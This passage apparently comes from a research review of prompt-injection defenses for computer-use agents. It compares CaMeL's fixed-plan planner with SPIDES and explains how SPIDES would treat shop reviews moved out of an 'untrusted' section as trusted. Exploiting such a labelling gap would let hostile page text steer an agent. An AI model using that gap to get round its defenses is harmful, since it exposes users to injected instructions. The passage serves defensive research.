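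After a failure, an ordinary agent can look at the screen and try something else. CaMeL's planner can write another plan, but the design withholds what the screen shows, so the new plan is a guess made without knowing what went wrong. This is one reason the results improved so much between one attempt and five.

Foerster and colleagues argue that computer tasks are more predictable than they seem, and their results partly support this. But the planner could draw on general knowledge of programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome, and the researchers did not test redesigned versions. An experiment like TimeWarp would show how much worse a fixed plan works when a program is redesigned. Fixing the plan in advance also doesn't prevent timing errors, because the agent clicks at a position the screen reader reported earlier.

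SPIDES lets the agent choose each step after looking at the page, so it can adapt to a new layout. But the labels SPIDES relies on may become wrong after a redesign, because text without a label of its own inherits one from the section that contains it. If a shop moves its reviews out of a section labelled "untrusted" and forgets to label them again, SPIDES treats them as trusted, and the page still looks normal to customers.
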